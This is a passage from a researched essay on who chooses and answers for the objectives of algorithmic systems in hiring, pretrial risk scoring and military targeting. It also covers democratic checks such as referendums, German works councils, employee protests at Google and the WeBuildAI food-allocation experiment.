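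The department mainly argues that liability will push employers to make decisions by race, because nearly every hiring test produces some gap between groups and employers who fear lawsuits will try to close it. The opinion cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated against the people who passed.

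The opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, vendors that drop inputs to meet the four-fifths rule might be breaking the law by trying to comply with it. This tension is real, but the department's solution also removes most of the pressure on employers to check whether a test measures anything useful. A vendor could respond to a racial gap by finding a better measure of job performance, which would also help the employer.

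The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and applicants can still sue. It also interprets the law on race and sex, while the 15,000 people in the Workday group are suing under a separate law on age. In March, Lin cited the EEOC's longstanding view that the age law protects applicants. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing disparate-impact law. The limit therefore still applies despite the retreat, but applicants are left to pay for the lawyers and statisticians, and usually to find out for themselves that software rejected them.

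### What the rules demand of an objective

Much of the newer law on hiring software requires employers to run tests or make disclosures but does not limit the software's objectives. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the clearest example. An employer that uses an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool ten business days before using it. The law does not limit how much bias the audit may find. An employer could publish a report in which women pass at half the rate of men and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

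For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and leaves each employer to decide whether its tool does. An employer with a bad audit has a strong reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

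In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The city had examined 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Mills reports that the city has investigated on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The fines are for failing to audit or give notice, so an employer can avoid them without changing the model.

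| Rule | Main duty | Limit on the objective | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Audit, publish, notify | None | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Get consent, show the report, correct errors | None | Eightfold says it isn't covered |
| California's employment rules | Avoid unjustified unequal effects; keep records for four years | Through effects | In force since October 2025 |
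| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Through effects | Court stayed enforcement in April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Document the objective; avoid banned uses | Direct for a few uses | Bans in force; main duties for hiring start in December 2027 |

California's rules apply ordinary discrimination law to automated tools and cover vendors that act as employers' agents. They also let a court consider whether a company tested for bias and what it did about the results, which gives companies a reason to test and to fix any bias they find. Texas, by contrast, prohibits only intentional discrimination by AI, according to the National Law Review. A vendor that sells nationwide has to either satisfy the strictest state with a single model or build different versions.

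Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The rule doesn't specify which objective employers should choose for the software, but they can't avoid liability for a bad one by blaming the software.

Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed a broader duty, requiring both developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the state was forcing its own ideology into private AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In April 2026, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the law. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the judge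 agreed and suspended enforcement two months before the law was due to take effect.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating objectives themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned a few. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use it to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The second ban has an exception for tools that support a human assessment of objective facts linked to a crime, so many reoffending scores probably fall outside it.

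The Act classes most tools for screening applicants as high-risk. Their vendors will have to document "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. This is close to Kasy's proposal that anyone who runs an automated decision system should state its objective. But applicants generally won't see this documentation, which is meant for regulators, and vendors of hiring tools will mostly certify their own compliance. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

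### Who pays when a judge relies on a score

Criminal courts have even less liability than employers. American judges are immune from damages for their rulings, even when a faulty score leads them to jail someone needlessly. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* limited how judges may use COMPAS but made nobody liable for its errors.

In 2017 a New Jersey court released a man whom police had arrested on a gun charge, and prosecutors accused him of murdering Christian Rodgers days after his release. Rodgers's mother sued the Arnold Foundation, which owned the Public Safety Assessment, arguing that the tool was a defective product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because New Jersey's product-liability law covers goods sold commercially, and the assessment is neither a physical object nor for sale.

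The decision makes legal sense, and a win for the family might have done harm by giving the foundation a strong reason to make its scores harsher. Relatives of a murder victim can find a lawyer and point to one release, but someone jailed needlessly for two months can't prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. So the foundation would have had to pay for wrongful releases but never for wrongful detentions.

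### Why blame is hard to place in war

The AI Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so none of its duties would apply to a program like Lavender. The laws of war do apply, but they focus on people who commit crimes. A war crime generally requires that someone intended to attack civilians or knew that it would happen. Commanders can also be guilty if they failed to stop crimes that they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. Because software can't commit a crime, this rule applies only if a human subordinate committed one.

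In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that it is wrong to use a weapon if no one can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He reasoned that the programmer didn't choose the target and may have warned of the risks, the commander couldn't predict what the machine would do, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

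The second step is the weakest. A commander who uses a system knowing it is wrong one time in ten has chosen to accept that risk, much like one who fires inaccurate artillery into a town. If the officers' accounts of Gaza are right, investigators would have plenty of human decisions to examine, but they would struggle because different people made them and the records are secret.

Developers are even better protected. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure had held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A software company therefore has good reason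 to get the Pentagon to approve the target criteria. This leaves the choice of criteria with the military, but gives the company little financial reason to object to bad ones.

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, no matter who wrote their software. But victims can rarely enforce this responsibility, because governments are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts.

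Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so one major military power can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted in favour but opposed a similar resolution the following year. The convention's expert group had until the review conference in November 2026 to finish its proposals, and there is still no binding treaty.

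Even a successful treaty might miss much of the problem. The group's draft text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack a target without human intervention. Like the American directive, the text would probably exclude a program such as Lavender, because an officer approves each target.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although designers had largely determined what the operators could see and do.

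Her idea fits some of what vendors and armed forces say. Workday's statement that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" makes the recruiter answerable, and the Israeli army's statement that people decide makes the officer who approves a strike answerable. Either statement may be true, but a recruiter who sees only the top twenty names can hardly be blamed for passing over the candidate ranked twenty-first.

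A case from the Iraq war is a good test of whom the law holds answerable, because the operators were obvious people to blame. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and the soldiers operating the battery, who had about a minute to decide, wrongly chose to fire.

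The British inquiry did not blame the soldiers. The Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), says that they had followed their rules of engagement and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The investigators also criticised the software's criteria for recognising a missile, which covered weapons from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat that Iraq posed. The army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, but given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

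So operators don't always take the blame. This inquiry had the backing of the dead men's government and could examine how the system classified targets. A family in Gaza has no such investigator, and neither does a rejected applicant until a court orders the vendor to hand over its records. Elish's warning about blaming operators also covers only half of the problem. The investigators didn't blame the soldiers and found fault with the criteria, but their published summary doesn't name anyone who had to answer for choosing those criteria.

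## How legislatures, voters, workers and the public have gained a say

Courts and inquiries usually examine an objective after it has hurt someone. Legislators can set one in advance. Virginia's legislators named the share of nonviolent offenders they hoped to keep out of prison, and Louisiana's made a low risk score a condition of parole. Voters, campaigners and employees have had to rely on referendums, persuasion, labour law and the threat to resign.

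### California's referendum

In 2018 California's legislature voted to abolish cash bail and make courts use risk scores instead. According to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25 Preserving Cash Bail in California*, the law would have automatically freed most people arrested for misdemeanours and kept people accused of violent crimes in jail. For less serious felonies, a judge would have decided, with the score as advice. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold.

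California voters rejected the law in November 2020, so it never took effect. The vote was 9,358,226 to 7,232,380, or 56.4% to 43.6%, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

Voters could veto the whole law, but they could not vote to end cash bail without also voting for the scores. Some opponents wanted to keep cash bail. Others objected to the scores, including community groups that warned the law would "automate racial profiling", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020). If one in eight No voters wanted to end cash bail without the scores, and every Yes voter would have accepted that, a law without scores would have won with 50.6% of the vote.

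Voters also had little reason to think about what the scores would predict. The official summary, in *Referendum on Law That Replaced Money Bail with System Based on Public* (2020), described the new system as "based on public safety and flight risk" and did not mention an algorithm.

Parts of California already used risk scores before the vote, and the law would have made them compulsory throughout the state, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The voters stopped the state from imposing a tool but left each county free to choose one, along with whatever target the tool's owner had picked. Los Angeles and Calaveras counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) today.

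### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

Nine months before the referendum, the Pretrial Justice Institute, an important supporter of risk scores, turned against them. After years of encouraging American courts to adopt the scores, it wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that they "can no longer be a part of our solution". The institute had always opposed using them to decide whom to detain, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions of release, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

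The institute gave two main reasons. First, the scores come from records that reflect racism in policing and the courts, so using them deepens the inequality. Second, although some places that adopted the tools released many more people before trial, many didn't, and racial gaps persisted in both groups. Where reform had worked, the institute credited officials' commitment to jailing fewer people rather than the tools.

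New Jersey's experience can't show whether that last claim is true, because the state introduced its scores and its bail reform at the same time. But the institute was well placed to judge, since it had worked with many of these courts and had to admit its own mistake.

The institute could only try to persuade counties not to use the tools, and counties kept adopting the PSA. It also still opposed money bail, so a Californian who fully agreed with it had no good option on the ballot that November.

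### Works councils in Germany

German employees have a stronger position. In many workplaces they elect a works council, and the law requires the employer to get the council's agreement to any written guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Since 2021 the law has stated that this also applies when the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines.

According to *Auswahlrichtlinien mitbestimmen* (2022), a fact sheet from IG Metall, Germany's largest union, if the employer and the works council can't agree on selection guidelines, a conciliation board decides and its ruling takes the place of an agreement. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand guidelines that the employer hasn't proposed.

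If the call centre wanted to train its model on managers' ratings rather than problems solved or time in the job, its works council might refuse because it thinks managers are biased. The employer would then have to offer another target or persuade the board, on which each side has equal numbers and a neutral chair usually holds the deciding vote. The council can lose that vote, but the employer can't go ahead without approval from either the council or the board. The council has this power without owning any data or computers, so it is a clear exception to Kasy's claim about who chooses the objective.

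It's less certain which systems the rule covers. The union IG Metall argues in *Diskriminierung durch KI* (2023) that any AI tool for rating or selecting staff or applicants is in effect a selection guideline and needs consent, even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Covington, which advises employers, is more cautious. Its *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) says only that the right "may be triggered" when a company uses AI to set or apply such guidelines. On the union's reading, a résumé screener would need consent, but an employer's lawyer might answer that a vendor's ranking is only information for the recruiter.

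The EU's AI Act adds a weaker right. Employers will have to inform the works council before they use a high-risk system, but they won't need its agreement.

Applicants don't elect the council, so it might accept a model that unfairly rejects older applicants if the model also favoured internal candidates for promotion. Council members would still have some reason to care how the model judges applicants, since a bad hire becomes their colleague and the same software may later rate them too.

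### Google's employees and the Pentagon

Expertise is one of Kasy's four means of prediction, and engineers supply it, so they should have some influence over what their employer builds. They had some at Google in 2018, when roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

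The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Palantir's version was in use for targeting in Iran eight years later. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Employees tried again in April 2026, when news leaked of Google's deal to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 people signed an open letter against the deal, later rising to about a thousand. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A lawyer who examined the terms told Nolan that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use the government wants.

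Several things had weakened the employees. Layoffs had made jobs in technology less secure, and managers hoped that AI could replace some engineers. After 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used to organise. Probably more important, refusing had become pointless for Google because several rivals had accepted similar terms. It might also have been dangerous, since the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors for refusing.

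Persuasion from inside the company failed too. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes raising the issue over lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and then messaging the chief executive. Google never evaluated the framework Turner had proposed for such contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another DeepMind researcher, Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined to work on AI for electricity grids.

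Organisers at DeepMind's London office are now trying to replace petitions with a formal right for staff to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armed forces automate killing. In May, staff asked Google to recognise two unions and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a ballot covering 1,200 employees is due soon.

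A right to refuse would protect a researcher's conscience, but Google could give the work to someone else. The right would restrain the company only if many people with scarce skills used it together, and even then the Pentagon could turn to another supplier, as it did after 2018.

### Models that vote for people

All these groups could resist an objective, but few had a way to write one. *WeBuildAI* gave ordinary people a method for doing so, in an experiment with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue. The charity's volunteers take surplus food from shops and canteens to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff matched each donation with a recipient by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

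*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) asked 23 staff, recipients, volunteers and donors to decide how to balance need against distance when distributing donated food. The four groups had different interests. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so the poorest neighbourhoods get less.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions that showed two invented recipients and asked which should get the food. The recipients differed on eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since their last donation. The researchers then fitted a formula to each person's answers:

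score = β · x

Here x is the list of facts about a recipient, and β is the weights that best reproduce one person's choices. Suppose that person's answers imply a weight of 0.8 on poverty and −0.5 on travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A pantry in a very poor area (0.75) half an hour away (0.5) scores 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. One in a richer area (0.25) six minutes away (0.1) scores 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so this person's model sends the food to the poorer area despite the longer drive.

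Participants could also write a points rule by hand. They then saw both models without labels, compared them on 50 new questions and picked the one that represented them better. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. One of the five chose his rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than from a series of individual cases.

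When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every eligible organisation. If there are m organisations, the top one gets m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. This is the Borda count, a voting method that rewards options most people rank fairly high. All but one of the participants thought some groups' votes should count for more than others'. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

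The invented example below uses those shares and assumes that everyone in a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for pantry | Points for shelter | Points for school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry, shelter, school | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | School, shelter, pantry | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter, pantry, school | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | School, shelter, pantry | 0 | 11 | 22 |
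| **Total** | 100 | | 111 | 119 | 70 |

The shelter wins despite having the fewest first-choice votes, because nobody ranks it last. The software shows the twelve organisations with the most points to a staff member, who makes the final choice.

### What the food experiment found

*WeBuildAI* tested the finished system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that had received least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the staff's choices. The typical donation went to an area with a poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the typical distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, so evenness alone is weaker evidence for the method than the shift to poorer areas without longer drives.

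Through the process, the charity's staff also found that they had been applying different priorities, some favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but several didn't.

These results come from a simulation, which can't show whether the organisations would have accepted the food. The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member stressed travel time when comparing pairs of recipients, but poverty and income when writing a rule. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to how she worked in practice. Someone designing a process like this could influence the objective just by choosing the form of the questions.

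The people who eat the food had no model representing their views. Pantry staff spoke for them because, the researchers explained, these clients knew little about how deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Nearly all the participants were white, and most of those who reported their education had a degree. A court that did the same might consult defence lawyers and probation officers but no defendants.

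The method would also be harder to use in courts, because prosecutors and defendants may want opposite things. Everyone in Pittsburgh wanted to get food to people who needed it, and they disagreed mainly about the weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on polarised groups. They suggest hiring as another possible use. The research group has since worked with an international food rescue organisation to extend the method to more places, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*.

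### Panels chosen by lot and delegated votes

Kasy proposes two ways to give affected people control over objectives. One is sortition, choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts choose juries. A representative group of the people affected would meet regularly, hear evidence and decide. The other is liquid democracy, in which everyone can vote on an important question or give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on.

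A panel could set the cutoff for a bail score without understanding how the model works. Each member could say how many needless detentions are as bad as one new offence. Suppose nine members answer 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20. The middle answer is 3, which gives a cutoff of 25% by the formula for the two errors. The average is about 5.2, which gives a cutoff of 16%. A defendant with a 20% risk would go free if the panel used the middle answer but would be jailed if it used the average, so someone has to decide how to combine the answers before the panel gives them.

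The panel also has to include the right people. If 5% of a county's adults have been defendants, a random panel of 12 has about a 54% chance of including none of them. A panel of 100 would almost certainly include some, but only about five. Kasy wants to draw panels from the people affected. That would help, but somebody must then decide how many seats go to defendants, victims and neighbours.

Delegated voting lets people take part without studying every question. A job applicant, for instance, could give her vote on hiring software to a union or a disability group. But many people might delegate to the same celebrity or politician, and most applicants have no reason to keep voting on an employer's software after they find work. Delegated voting probably suits a stable group, such as a company's employees or the drivers on a delivery platform, better than a changing group of applicants or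 defendants.

Kasy presents both as proposals and gives no example of a court, employer or army that has used them to set an objective. *AI Literacy* (2026) notes that some forms of public participation in AI governance already exist, but calls them marginal compared with how widely organisations use AI.

### Advice and vetoes

A group may be able to block an objective but not choose a better one, or it may help design one but have no power to make anyone use it.

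| Group | Can it block an objective? | Can it choose one? |
|---|---|---|
| California voters | Yes, if a new state law imposes it | Not through a referendum on that law |
| Pretrial Justice Institute | No | No |
| German works councils | Yes, unless a conciliation board overrules them | Partly, by negotiating |
| Google employees | Only if managers fear losing them | No |
| *WeBuildAI* participants | No | They set the weights, but staff make the final choice |

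People who can only advise may be ignored. The Pretrial Justice Institute admits that it took about three years to act on the objections it heard from civil rights groups and people who had been through the courts, because it was too focused on fighting money bail. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people get tired of taking part if repeated consultations lead to nothing. Kasy's book also criticises projects that give people only a consulting role, because powerful interests can overrule them.

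A veto fixes that problem but tends to protect whatever already exists. California's voters blocked the risk scores and kept cash bail, which many of the scores' critics also thought unjust. The German arrangement partly avoids this because the conciliation board has to settle on a set of criteria, so neither side can win just by refusing. A court could similarly let its risk score lapse after a few years unless a panel renews it, with a judge choosing between two proposals if the panel and the court disagree.

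### Harsh majorities

Democratic control may be bad for defendants. Most voters don't expect to become defendants, and many fear crime, so they could easily choose a low risk-score cutoff that jails many people who would have stayed out of trouble. In Louisiana, elected legislators voted by large majorities to make the state's parole rules much stricter.

Supporters of panels can reply that majorities already influence these choices through legislators, elected prosecutors and, in many states, elected judges. A panel would at least have to see how many people would be jailed needlessly at each cutoff. This might make its members more lenient, but choosing them by lot doesn't guarantee it.

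It's safer to put some choices beyond any vote. Constitutional rights already do this in part, for example by making it very hard for a government to set different cutoffs by race. *WeBuildAI* raises the related idea of limiting participants to policies they can justify by principles that everyone accepts. Limits like these protect an unpopular minority better than a few reserved seats on a panel, though they give more power to the judges who interpret them.

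### People who can't be given a vote

In war, the people most affected by an AI system's objective are on the other side. No army will let enemy soldiers vote on its criteria for choosing targets, and it couldn't realistically consult civilians living near those soldiers. Kasy condemns AI-based warfare, but the areas where he suggests giving stakeholders a voice are social media, gig work, workplace automation and predictive policing.

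Letting an army's own citizens vote on the limit for civilian deaths would not solve this, because they benefit from a high limit and suffer none of the deaths.

The main substitute for a vote is a rule that both sides must follow, which the laws of war are meant to provide. Military lawyers are supposed to apply these laws on behalf of people who can't speak for themselves. But the lawyers belong to the army, and according to one Israeli officer, the army's international-law department approved the high limits in Gaza.

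A legislature could give some of that responsibility to people outside the armed forces without consulting the enemy. It could limit how many expected civilian deaths a commander may accept without an elected minister's approval, and require the armed forces to publish the limits they used after the war. Commanders would still choose the targets, knowing that the public would eventually see how many civilian deaths they had been willing to accept.
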